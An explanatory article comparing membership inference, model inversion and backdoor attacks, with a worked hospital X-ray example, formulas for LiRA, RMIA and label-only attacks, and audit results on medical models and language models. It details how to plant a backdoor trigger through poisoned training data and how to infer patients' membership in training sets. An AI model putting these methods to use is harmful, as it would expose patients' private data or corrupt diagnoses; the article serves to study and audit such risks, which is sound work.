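# Membership inference, model inversion and backdoor attacks on machine learning systems compared

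## What does each of the three attacks take from a model or do to it?

A membership inference attack reveals whether a given record was in a model's training data, the examples it learned from. A model inversion attack recovers some of what the data contained, such as a missing field in a person's record, a typical example or, sometimes, a whole record. A backdoor attack plants hidden behaviour in the model that appears only when an input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. Attackers usually do this by poisoning, which means adding or altering training data to change what the model learns. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies membership inference and model inversion as attacks that run from the model to the data, and poisoning as one that runs from the data to the model.

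### How a model learns and what it retains

A model is a function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Each training example usually pairs an input with the right answer, the label. A loss function measures how far the model's output falls from the label, and training adjusts the parameters in small steps to bring the average loss down. Rigaki and Garcia (2020), in *A Survey of Privacy Attacks in Machine Learning*, write the quantity to minimise as

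J(D; θ) = (1/m) Σ l(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

where D is the training set of m examples, xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and label of example i, θ stands for the parameters, f for the model and l for the loss. The sum runs over the training examples and nothing else. Training pushes the loss down on those m records directly, and any improvement on other people's records is a welcome by-product. Much of what follows comes from that asymmetry.

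A trained classifier usually returns a confidence score for each possible answer, a number between 0 and 1 that users read as a probability. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro (2023), in *Security and Privacy of AI*, define overfitting as fitting a limited set of examples so closely that the model does better on them than on new inputs from the same population. A model memorises when it retains details of particular training records beyond the general pattern. Overfitting and memorisation often occur together, but a model can do well on new inputs overall and still have memorised a few unusual records.

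Memorisation is not always a mistake that better engineering would remove. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, cites theoretical work by Vitaly Feldman in which a learner has to memorise some training labels to come close to the best possible accuracy.

### Three attacks on one hospital model

For example, a hospital might train a model on chest X-rays from its own archive. A doctor submits an X-ray and receives a probability of pneumonia, say 0.93. A fuller version of the model also takes a few fields from the patient's chart, such as age and smoking status.

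**Was this patient in the training data?** In this invented example, an attacker has a patient's X-ray, perhaps from an insurer's files, and knows that the patient had pneumonia. When the attacker submits the image, the model gives a 0.99 probability of pneumonia, compared with about 0.90 for similar X-rays from outside the training data. A common loss for such a model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer, which is about 0.01 for this patient and about 0.11 for the others. The higher probability and lower loss are evidence that the patient's X-ray was a member, meaning a record in the training data.

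This shift occurs in real medical models. Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* describes an audit by Moritz Knolle, Daniel Rückert and colleagues, who attacked models trained on seven kinds of medical data, including a set of 377,110 chest radiographs. A follow-up study, *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026), found that the shift also appears in later records from the same patients, including those made after their health had changed. This is a clinical problem as well as a privacy problem, because a returning patient's score may partly reflect who the patient is rather than what the new X-ray shows.

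The attacker already had the X-ray, so if the model was trained on a general archive, the attack mostly reveals that the patient was treated at this hospital. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) lists this sort of detail among the possible disclosures. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) goes further, arguing that if the training set is only a sample of the population, a person can plausibly deny whatever the attacker infers from it, and if the set covers everybody, membership reveals nothing new. That is a good argument against treating every successful attack as the exposure of a diagnosis, but it is much weaker when all the members share the sensitive fact. If the hospital had trained its model only on patients with a rare lung disease, learning that a patient was a member would reveal the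 diagnosis.

In model inversion, the attacker lacks part or all of a patient's record and uses the model to infer what it contained. Suppose the attacker knows a patient's X-ray, age and diagnosis but not whether the patient smokes. The attacker can submit the record once with "smoker" and once with "non-smoker", and keep the value whose prediction better fits the known diagnosis, taking into account how common smoking is among such patients. This form, which fills in one unknown field, is called attribute inference. Another form starts from an image of random noise and adjusts the pixels until the model predicts pneumonia with near certainty, which yields a kind of composite pneumonia X-ray.

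Such a composite resembles the training data only if the members of the class look alike, as *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) points out. Pneumonia patients' X-rays vary, so a composite of them would probably not resemble any particular patient's. In a face-recognition model, where each class is one person, the same procedure can produce that person's face.

**Can a small mark on the image force the answer "healthy"?** It can if someone has prepared the model for it. Before training, the attacker stamps a small mark on some X-rays in the archive and labels all of those "healthy", including the ones that show pneumonia. The model learns the ordinary signs of disease from the untouched images, and from the stamped ones it learns that the mark outweighs them. Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, write the stamping as

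x′ = x · (1 − m) + r · m

where x is the clean image, r is the trigger, and the mask m equals 1 at the trigger's pixels and 0 everywhere else. In other words, the trigger replaces the pixels under it and leaves the rest alone.

The backdoor experiment used a public collection of 112,120 chest radiographs from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 diseases. The trigger was a black square of 3 by 3 pixels, and the target was the false presence of a disease. Forcing "healthy" would take the same steps with a different label. At its best point in training, the backdoored model reported the chosen disease on 99.9% of the test images that carried the trigger and should not have had that label. It performed about as well as the control on clean images, so a hospital that checked it on ordinary test data would not have noticed the backdoor. The trigger was on 40% of the training images, and few outsiders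 could tamper with that much of a hospital's archive. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a trigger can do than of how easily anyone could plant one.

Nwadike and colleagues name insurers, individual practitioners and companies seeking drug or device approvals among those with a motive to manipulate diagnoses. They cite an estimate that fraud accounts for 3 to 15% of the $3.3 trillion that the United States spends on health care each year.

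### What the attacker can see, and how to score an attack

With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's answers to queries; with white-box access, the attacker also sees its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box access more strictly, to include knowledge of the training data. Label-only access is the form of black-box access that gives the attacker the least information. In the hospital example, the screen shows "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" but not the score of 0.93. Rigaki and Garcia note that most black-box papers assume the attacker gets the scores, so their results may not apply to a system that shows only the label.

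Membership inference usually needs only black-box access. Noise-to-image inversion needs more, because the attacker has to work out how each pixel affects the output, and the direct way to do that is to compute backwards through the parameters. *ML-Doctor* (2021), a comparison of several attacks, therefore treats white-box access as a requirement for model inversion. It leaves out an existing black-box version because that version performed worse. A backdoor attacker must be able to change the training data, the training code or the parameters, not just see them. Someone must also get the trigger into an input later.

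A membership attack is scored by two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack correctly identifies as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly identifies as members. Suppose the hospital trained its model on data from 10,000 residents of a city of one million, and an attack has a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Run on the whole city, the attack flags 1,000 members and 9,900 non-members, so more than 90% of the people it flags are not members. If the false-positive rate were 0.01% instead, it would flag 1,000 members and 99 non-members, and about 91% of the people flagged would be members.

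Most attacks give each record a score, and the attacker chooses how high it must be before calling the record a member. AUC summarizes performance over all possible cut-offs. It is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, and it equals the probability that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUC is an average, it can hide a serious risk to a few people. An attack that identifies 1% of members with certainty and guesses about everyone else has an AUC of only 0.505, yet it exposes 100 of the hospital's 10,000 patients. The true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate is therefore more informative, and researchers now usually use it to judge strong methods such as the likelihood-ratio attack.

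Inversion has no single yardstick. Researchers measure how close a reconstruction comes to the real record, or how often a guessed attribute is right.

The main measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Nwadike and colleagues count only stamped images whose true label lacks the target disease, since a model could correctly find the disease in the others without a backdoor. They also set a minimum confidence, and their results show why a success rate needs a baseline. At a minimum confidence of 0.6, their control on clean data reached 57% at its highest point in training. At 0.9 the control fell to 27%, while the backdoored model stayed at 99.8%. Accuracy on clean inputs also matters, because a backdoor that reduces it is soon noticed.

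| | Membership inference | Model inversion | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Confidentiality of the training data | Confidentiality of the training data | Integrity of the model's answers |
| Moment of attack | Use | Use | Training, then again in use |
| Access needed | A candidate record and black-box queries | Some prior knowledge, plus black-box or (for many of the stronger attacks) white-box access | A way to alter data, code or parameters, and a way to get the trigger into an input |
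| Who suffers | The person whose record was in the training data | The same person; with attribute inference, sometimes anyone who fits the pattern | The person the answer is about, and whoever relies on it |
| Measure of success | True-positive rate at a low false-positive rate; AUC | Closeness to the real record; share of attributes or records recovered | Attack success rate, alongside accuracy on clean inputs |

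The table describes the usual case. In federated learning, where several hospitals, for example, train a joint model by exchanging parameter updates instead of patient data, a dishonest participant can carry out the two privacy attacks during training.

### Where the three sit in the NIST taxonomy

As of December 2026, the latest edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, AI 100-2, was from March 2025. In it, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system (predictive or generative), the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive systems such as the hospital's, there are three goals: to make the system unavailable, to violate its integrity, or to compromise privacy. Membership inference (NISTAML.033) and data reconstruction (NISTAML.032), which includes model inversion, come under privacy. Backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) comes under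 integrity and is the only kind of attack in the literature that requires control of both training and test data. For generative systems, the index lists backdoor poisoning under both integrity and privacy, so the two goals are less separate than they appear in the table above.

Evasion and model extraction are easy to confuse with these attacks. Evasion, like a backdoor attack, alters an input to get a wrong answer, but it works on a model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker searches for a change to the X-ray that happens to fool the model, whereas someone who plants a backdoor creates the weakness in advance and can then use the same mark on any image. Model extraction, or model theft, uses a model's answers to copy it. The immediate victim is the model's owner, but a thief with a good copy can then attack the training data with nearly white-box access.

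### The several meanings of "model inversion"

Papers define model inversion in different ways. Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term for attacks that reconstruct a representative of a class. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) notes that it is also used as another name for attribute inference. *SoK* (2025), a review of privacy technologies, uses it to mean reconstructing training samples, and treats attribute inference as a subset of membership inference. In *Inference Attacks*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) collected a page of such conflicts. One paper they include treats membership inference as a kind of model inversion, and another treats it as a kind of attribute inference. Two papers can therefore both report a successful model inversion when one has produced a blurry composite and the other a real patient's X-ray.

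Model inversion here means any recovery of training data content from a trained model, whether an attribute, a typical example or a whole record. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and the survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) use the term in much the same way. The survey formally defines the attack as using a trained model and some prior knowledge K to find a reverse function that recovers the training data or sensitive characteristics represented in the model. K may be the other fields of a patient's chart, or public X-rays that show what a chest generally looks like. Even with this knowledge, attacks usually recover typical examples, attributes or part of the training set, and rarely all of it.

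## How can an outsider tell whether a record was used in training?

Researchers describe membership inference as a guessing game between a trainer and an attacker. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, set it out in four steps:

1. The trainer draws a training set at random from a population and trains a model on it.
2. The trainer tosses a fair coin. On heads, the trainer picks a record from the training set. On tails, the trainer draws a fresh record from the population.
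3. The attacker receives the record with its correct label and can query the model. The attacker also knows what the population looks like.
4. The attacker guesses "member" or "non-member".

The record alone gives nothing away, because any particular record is as likely to turn up after heads as after tails. An attacker who wins more than half the time must be getting information from the model. Yeom and colleagues measure that information as membership advantage:

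advantage = 2 · Pr(correct guess) − 1 = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

Random guessing has an advantage of 0 and a perfect attack has an advantage of 1. An attacker who correctly flags 60% of members and wrongly flags 40% of non-members has an advantage of 0.2. (The same paper defines a parallel attribute advantage for attacks that fill in a missing field.)

The game makes the attacker's task easier, because the attacker starts with the complete record and knows that half of all candidates are members. In most real populations, the share of members is far smaller.

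### Thresholds on the loss

Training lowers a model's loss on the records it uses, so the simplest attack guesses that a record was used in training if its loss falls below a cut-off. Yeom and colleagues set the cut-off at the model's average training loss, which developers often publish. The attack takes one query per record.

They also prove how one version of this attack depends on overfitting. In this version, the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and the attacker calls every correctly classified record a member. The advantage then equals the model's accuracy on its training data minus its accuracy on new data. If the model is right on 95% of training records and 85% of new ones, the advantage is 0.10 and the attacker wins 55% of games.

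Yeom and colleagues did better with the finer-grained loss. They tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in 10 classes, and CIFAR-100, which has the same format but 100 classes. Guessing would give a precision, the share of flagged records that were in the training set, of 50%. The attack's precision was 69% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, but only 50.5% on images of handwritten digits.

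These averages hide a serious weakness. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested the loss threshold on a CIFAR-10 model with 92% accuracy on new images. The attack was right 60% of the time overall. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attacker should be most certain of membership, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest loss, every image was a non-member, so the attack could reliably identify some non-members but not members.

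A single cut-off on a model's loss doesn't account for how easy each record is. Any competent model gives a textbook X-ray of pneumonia a low loss, whether or not it trained on that X-ray. A strange X-ray may get a low loss only from a model that has memorised it. The same low loss can therefore be stronger evidence of membership for the strange X-ray, but a single cut-off counts it equally for both.

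### Shadow models

An attacker can learn what membership looks like by training other models on known data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced this method and called the attacker's own models shadow models. Later papers often call them reference models. The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker gathers data that resembles the target model's training data.
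2. The attacker trains several shadow models on different samples of it, with the same method as the target. If the method is a trade secret, the attacker can pay the same commercial service to train them.
3. The attacker queries each shadow model with records from its training set and with an equal number from outside it, and marks the outputs "in" or "out".
4. On these marked outputs the attacker trains a further classifier, the attack model, to tell "in" from "out". There is a separate one for each class, since a model's outputs look different from class to class.
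5. The attacker queries the target with the candidate record and runs the output through the attack model.

Shokri and colleagues found ways for an outsider to do the first step, which looks like the hard one. The attacker can make up records from published statistics about the population, or can use the target model to search for them. The search starts with a random record, changes a few fields at a time, and keeps the changes that raise the model's confidence in a chosen class. This search took about 156 queries per synthetic record for shopping histories with 600 yes-or-no fields. It might fail on high-resolution images because there are far too many possible inputs to search.

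The best-known results come from attacks on services that Google and Amazon sold in 2016, which trained a model on a customer's data without disclosing the method. Shokri and colleagues uploaded 10,000 shopping records in 100 classes and attacked the resulting models. Median precision across the classes was 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon's default settings, and the attack found nearly all the members. With synthetic data from the target model, precision against Google was still about 90%, but the attack found only about half of the members. Against a Google model of hospital stays in Texas, precision was above 70% for half of the classes.

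Overfitting explains only part of this result. Google's shopping model correctly classified 99.9% of its training records and 65.6% of new ones. An attacker who called every correctly classified record a member would have had a precision of about 60%, so the confidence scores added a great deal. But when Google's service trained a model on census data with almost no gap between training and test accuracy, the attack's precision was 50.3%. The experiments showed that commercial models could leak membership through their ordinary interface, but they are weak evidence about services that train differently today.

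The extra work of training shadow models did not always improve precision much. On CIFAR-10, Yeom and colleagues' one-query attack had a precision of 69%, compared with 72 to 74% for shadow models. The difference was larger on CIFAR-100, where the one-query attack had a precision of 87% and shadow models had more than 99%.

### LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack

Shokri's attack model applies the same test to every record in a class, while the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) from Carlini and colleagues tailors the test to each record. The attacker estimates how models behave on the record when they have trained on it and when they have not, then checks which group the target model resembles.

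The approach rests on a result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Among all tests with a given false-positive rate, the one that catches the most members compares how probable the evidence is if the record is a member with how probable it is if the record is not. Ideally the evidence would be the whole model, but nobody can compute the probability of a particular set of millions of parameters. LiRA therefore reduces the evidence to one number, the model's confidence p in the record's correct label, and rescales it with the logit function:

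φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

Confidences bunch up near 1. The logit spreads them out, turning 0.99 into 4.6 and 0.999 into 6.9. Carlini and colleagues found that the logits roughly follow a normal distribution, while raw confidences and losses do not.

The attacker trains many reference models, half of them with the candidate record and half without it. The first half gives a mean μ_in and a standard deviation σ_in for the rescaled confidence, and the second half gives μ_out and σ_out. The attacker then queries the target, obtains φ_obs, and computes

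Λ = N(φ_obs; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ_obs; μ_out, σ_out²)

where N is the height of the normal curve at that point. If Λ exceeds a chosen cut-off, the attacker calls the record a member.

Suppose that for one patient's X-ray the members' mean is 4, the non-members' mean is 2, and both standard deviations are 1. In ordinary terms, a typical model gives the right diagnosis a probability of about 98% if it trained on the X-ray and 88% if it did not. The hospital's model gives 97%, which is 3.5 on the logit scale. Then

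Λ = exp(−(3.5 − 4)²/2) / exp(−(3.5 − 2)²/2) = exp(1) ≈ 2.7

The observed confidence is 2.7 times as likely if the X-ray was a member as if it was not. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) gives the LiRA score as the natural logarithm of this ratio, which here is 1. A score of 0 would be no evidence of membership or non-membership. In the coin-toss game, a ratio of 2.7 makes membership 73% likely. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, the same ratio raises the probability from 1% to just under 3%.

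The same four numbers show how exposed this X-ray is in general:

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²)) = Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92

Here Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. The formula works because AUC is the probability that a score from a model trained with the record is higher than a score from a model trained without it. The difference between two independent normal scores is also normal, here with mean 2 and variance 2, so it is positive 92% of the time. This AUC compares scores for a single record across many possible models, whereas an ordinary AUC ranks different records on one model. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) uses such record-level scores in its audit of medical models.

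Even with an AUC of 0.92, the attacker may still be unsure whether a record was used in training. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, the attacker needs a likelihood ratio of about 890 to be 90% certain that a particular candidate is one. To reach that ratio for this X-ray, the model would have to give the right diagnosis a probability of more than 99.8%, and fewer than 1% of models trained on the X-ray would do so.

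Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks on the same models, using 256 reference models. The table gives the share of correct guesses when half the candidates are members, and the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: correct guesses | CIFAR-10: members found | CIFAR-100: correct guesses | CIFAR-100: members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
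| Shadow models | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

LiRA is only modestly more accurate overall than earlier attacks, but it identifies far more members while making few mistakes.

Training the reference models takes a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues trained a CIFAR model in six minutes, so training 256 of them one after another would take about a day, but large medical models would take longer. The attacker can use the same reference models to test many candidate records if each record is in half of the training sets, but has to know the candidates before training starts.

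To avoid this, an attacker can use offline LiRA, which trains all its reference models without the candidates. The attacker then measures how unusual the target's confidence would be if the candidate were a non-member. In the X-ray example, the target's score of 3.5 is 1.5 standard deviations above the non-member mean, and about 7% of models not trained on the X-ray would score that high.

### RMIA: one or two reference models

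Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, cut the number of reference models to one or two. In their robust membership inference attack, RMIA, the attacker compares the candidate x with other records z from the same population:

LR(x, z) = [Pr(x | θ) / Pr(x)] / [Pr(z | θ) / Pr(z)]

Pr(x | θ) is the target model's confidence in the correct label of x, and Pr(x) is the reference models' average confidence in that label. The first bracket measures how much more confident the target is about x than the reference models are, and the second does the same for z.

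Suppose the target's confidence is 0.97 for the candidate X-ray and the reference average is 0.88, so the first bracket is 0.97/0.88, or about 1.10. For another patient's X-ray, the target's confidence is 0.90 and the reference average is 0.91, so the second bracket is about 0.99. The ratio of the two brackets is about 1.11. The attacker repeats the test with many comparison records, and the candidate's score is the percentage of them for which this ratio is at least γ, a threshold the attacker chooses. When γ is 1, an attacker who flags candidates with scores of at least 95% should expect a false-positive rate of about 5%.

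This saves computation because RMIA needs only an average from the reference models, while LiRA needs the centre and spread of two distributions for every record. The comparison records require only queries, and in one test 2,500 of them worked nearly as well as 25,000. If none of the reference models trained on the candidate record, their average will be a little too low, so the attacker scales it up.

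With one reference model on CIFAR-10, RMIA had an AUC of 0.69 and offline LiRA had 0.53. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, RMIA found 1.2% of members and offline LiRA found 0.5%. With four reference models, RMIA found 2.9% at the same rate and offline LiRA found 1.0%. Even full LiRA, which trains half of its models on the candidates, found only 1.4%. With 254 models, both full attacks had an AUC of 0.72, but at the 0.01% false-positive rate RMIA still found more members (4.3%) than LiRA (3.4%).

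Other researchers dispute which attack ranks first. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue that no newer method beats LiRA when the attacker has more than 128 reference models. They cite a comparison in which LiRA identified substantially more vulnerable records than RMIA at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. There is less disagreement about attacks with few reference models. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* describes LiRA as close to random guessing with two reference models. Zarifzadeh and colleagues' figures support this for the offline version, with an AUC of 0.54, but less so for the full version, with 0.64.

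The offline version may be weak however many reference models the attacker trains. Carlini and colleagues reported that it lost at most a fifth of the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran the published code with 127 reference models and got an AUC of only 0.55 on CIFAR-10. An outsider who cannot train hundreds of models is therefore better off with RMIA, and may not have to train any, since Knolle and colleagues used one publicly available chest X-ray model as their reference.

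### When the model returns only a label

All of these attacks can use confidence scores, but many systems show only the predicted label. Guessing that every correctly classified record was in the training data still works without the scores. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) calls this the gap attack and uses it as a baseline. The paper improves on it by measuring how much a record can be altered before the model changes its prediction.

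A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each answer, and the border between regions is its decision boundary. Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, found that members tend to lie farther from this boundary than non-members. For logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, the connection with confidence is exact:

distance to the boundary = φ(p) / ‖w‖

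where ‖w‖ is the overall size of the model's weights and φ is the same logit that LiRA uses. The attacker can therefore recover a hidden confidence score, up to a constant factor, by finding the distance. In deep neural networks the relation is only approximate, but the experiments suggest that it is close enough.

The attacker finds the distance by starting from a random input that the model labels differently and moving along the boundary towards the candidate, using queries to the model as a guide. This took about 2,500 queries and cost about 25 cents per record. On CIFAR-100 the attack was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 88.1% for an attack with full confidence scores. However, the gap attack alone reached 83.5%, so these models were heavily overfitted, and checking whether their answers were correct was enough to reveal most of the leak. A method that needs fewer queries, which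 shifts or rotates the image slightly and records how often the answer stays correct, reached 84.6%.

Defences that only alter a model's confidence scores don't stop attacks that rely on its predicted labels. On the shopping data, one such defence cut the accuracy of a confidence-based attack from 86.1% to 50.0%, no better than guessing. A label-only attack that added random noise to each record stayed at 87.4%, because the defence didn't change the labels.

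The early label-only attacks had the same fault as the loss threshold, since they applied one cut-off distance to every record. Peng, Maji and colleagues (2024), in *OSLO*, found that the best of them had a precision of only 71.4% on CIFAR-10, even with the strictest cut-off that still found at least 1% of members. Their own attack trains several models on similar data and uses them to alter each record just enough to fool a model that has not trained on it. The attacker then submits the altered record to the target once and calls the record a member if the target still gives the correct answer. This raised precision to 96.2% and cut the number of queries per record from thousands to one. As with shadow models, though, the attacker needs data much like the training data. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) applies the label-only approach to language models that return only text.

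### Why average accuracy misleads

As in the hospital example, false accusations can outnumber correct ones when members are rare. If 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 are members and an attack finds half of them, it makes 500 correct accusations. It also makes 990 wrong ones at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only about 10 at a rate of 0.01%.

Average accuracy barely registers the difference. In the coin-toss game the attacker is right 74.5% of the time at the higher false-positive rate and 75.0% at the lower. Membership advantage hardly moves either, from 0.49 to 0.50. Both measures give members and non-members equal weight, although this population has 99 non-members for every member. Precision takes the imbalance into account:

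precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where π is the share of members among the candidates, TPR is the true-positive rate and FPR is the false-positive rate.

Jebreel and Sánchez point out that researchers usually set the cut-off using the target model's scores on known members and non-members. A real attacker does not have that information and must set the cut-off using reference models. When Jebreel and Sánchez set it that way, the false-positive rate no longer matched the one they had aimed for.

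Researchers tested LiRA on CIFAR-10 models that they had trained with several standard precautions against overfitting. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the precautions alone reduced the share of members that the attack found from 10.3% to 2.7%. When the researchers used reference models to set a cut-off for a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied widely between targets. Precision averaged 91% when one candidate in ten was a member and 67% when one in a hundred was. The records that the attack flagged at the lowest false-positive rates also changed considerably when the researchers repeated the whole procedure with new random seeds.

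A hospital auditing its own model knows which records were used in training, so it can count the records that the attack wrongly identifies as training data. An outsider does not have this information and cannot tell whether a particular run of the attack is precise.

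## When does membership inference succeed, and whose records are exposed?

A membership inference attack can work only if training on a record changes how the model responds to it. The size of that change depends on the model, how it was trained, and the record.

### Overfitting

Yeom and colleagues proved a general version of the link between overfitting and membership advantage. Suppose that a model's loss on any record lies between 0 and some limit B. The attacker computes the model's loss on the candidate and answers "non-member" with a probability equal to that loss divided by B. The attacker's advantage is then

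advantage = (average loss on new records − average loss on training records) / B

Advantage is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which equals the share of non-members called "non-member" minus the share of members called "non-member". For this attacker, those shares are the average losses on new records and training records, respectively, each divided by B. If losses run from 0 to 4 and average 0.2 on training records and 0.6 on new ones, the advantage is 0.1.

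The difference in average loss is the generalisation gap, the usual measure of overfitting, so any overfitted model with a bounded loss leaks membership. The common logarithmic loss is unbounded, but Yeom and colleagues found a similar relation between overfitting and leakage for models that predict a number and make normally distributed errors. If the standard deviation of the errors is twice as large on new records as on training records, an attacker who knows both standard deviations has an advantage of about 0.32.

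Overfitting is sufficient for an attack but not necessary. Yeom and colleagues showed this with dishonest training software that shares secret keys with the attacker. For each training record, the software uses a key to compute a scrambled input and an arbitrary label, and adds the pair to the training data. The attacker later scrambles a candidate record in the same way and checks whether the model returns the arbitrary label. With ten classes and three keys, a non-member would pass all three checks by chance about once in a thousand times. The model behaves almost normally on ordinary inputs, so its generalisation gap stays small. The image classifiers that Yeom and colleagues built this way lost very little accuracy.

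Few trainers are dishonest in this way, but an honestly trained model with a small generalisation gap can still expose the few records it has memorised.

### Unusual records: an audit of medical models

Knolle and colleagues measured how exposed individual patients are. They used seven clinical datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of mammograms, skin photographs, retinal images, electrocardiograms and emergency-department records. The smallest had 16,523 records and the largest 418,007.

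For each dataset, the researchers trained 200 target models on random halves of the patients, so about 100 models had trained on each patient's records and about 100 had not. They used these two groups to compute an AUC for each record, then gave each patient the AUC of their most exposed record. The models had about 1.5 million parameters, and the researchers took steps to prevent overfitting.

Pooling all the records, as is usual, made the attacks look close to guessing. But every dataset contained a small group of highly exposed patients, and for some patients the attack was nearly perfect. Even the pooled true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.01% did not show how exposed these patients were. Taking each patient's highest score inflates the results a little, since some scores are high by chance. But with about 100 models trained with each record and about 100 without it, a record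 that leaks nothing should score 0.5, give or take about 0.04, so chance cannot explain scores near 1.

The most exposed records tended to come from small groups. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset, even though the models predicted breast density and had no access to tumour findings. Images of extremely dense breasts were more than eight times as common. In the emergency-department data, the most exposed 1% contained 126% more records from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, than expected from their share of the dataset. The excess was 31% for Black patients and 18% for patients with cancer.

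A likely reason is that a model can learn what an ordinary mammogram looks like from thousands of others, so any one of them changes the model very little. But it has few other examples of an unusual mammogram to learn from. Group size explains only part of the pattern, because its correlation with exposure was weak to moderate. Most members of these groups were outside the most exposed 1%. A 13-fold excess means that about 13% of the suspicious mammograms were in that 1%, compared with a little over 2% of Medicaid records.

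An attacker may not need the whole record. Knolle and colleagues blanked out all but 20 of the 64 fields in the emergency-department records, leaving details such as the patient's age, sex, vital signs and main complaints. They also tested electrocardiograms with only one of the usual 12 leads. The attacks generally became weaker, but some patients still had high scores. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out that somebody else may also match the partial details an attacker knows, so a positive result may not identify the right person.

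Most of these tests required many specially trained models, but Knolle and colleagues used RMIA to attack two public chest X-ray models as an outsider might, without training any models of their own. The AUC was 0.61 for the model trained on X-rays from Stanford and 0.65 for the one trained on X-rays from a Boston hospital.

Those two figures may overstate how well the attack identifies individual records, because the non-members for each model were X-rays from the other model's hospital. A model trained at Stanford could be more confident about any Stanford X-ray, including one it had never trained on, and the attack would count that confidence as evidence of membership. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge this difference between members and non-members and argue that a real attacker would face it too.

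### Repetition and dataset size

A large language model usually trains for only about one epoch, or pass, over a huge body of text, so each document has little chance to leave a trace. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested how well a strong attack could still identify training documents. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random halves of a collection of web text. They ran LiRA with 128 reference models against each target, which few real attackers could afford.

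Each target model was first trained for one epoch on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard recipe. The AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. More reference models would hardly have helped, since going from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%. For one model, 713 of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores were members, and the other 287 were false positives. For many texts, the attack's classification could also change with the order of the training data.

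Training on the same records more than once raised the attack's AUC. Against a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes through half of it, which is the same total amount of training. The second pass seems to account for nearly all of the increase, because the AUC was only 0.628 after one pass through the half-sized dataset. For a model with 140 million parameters, ten epochs raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. But at the lowest false-positive rates, the attack found fewer members after the later epochs, so a higher AUC did not mean more confident identifications.

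Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the effect of single documents. They used OLMo 2 1B, a language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and the order of that data. They reran a late stage of training on 50 billion tokens and replaced a small part of the text with their own documents. A coin flip decided which document from each of 7,814 matched pairs went into the training data. As the reference, they used the institute's own model, trained from the same random seed without these documents.

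Even with this nearly ideal reference, one exposure was rarely enough to identify a document. The AUC was 0.767, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the attack found only 3.8% of members. A refined score raised this to 8.8%, and separate cut-offs for each type of document raised it to 31.4%. The researchers also inserted scientific papers up to 32 times, and the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures. The attack began to catch most members at a false-positive rate of 1% between four and eight exposures.

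The traces also fade. Documents inserted in roughly the first sixth of this training stage kept at most about 21% of their peak effect by its end. Hayes and colleagues likewise found that texts from late in training were more exposed, as were longer texts. The later training that turns a language model into an assistant removed much less of the effect. When Banaei and colleagues ran the institute's full procedure, 89% of the average effect remained.

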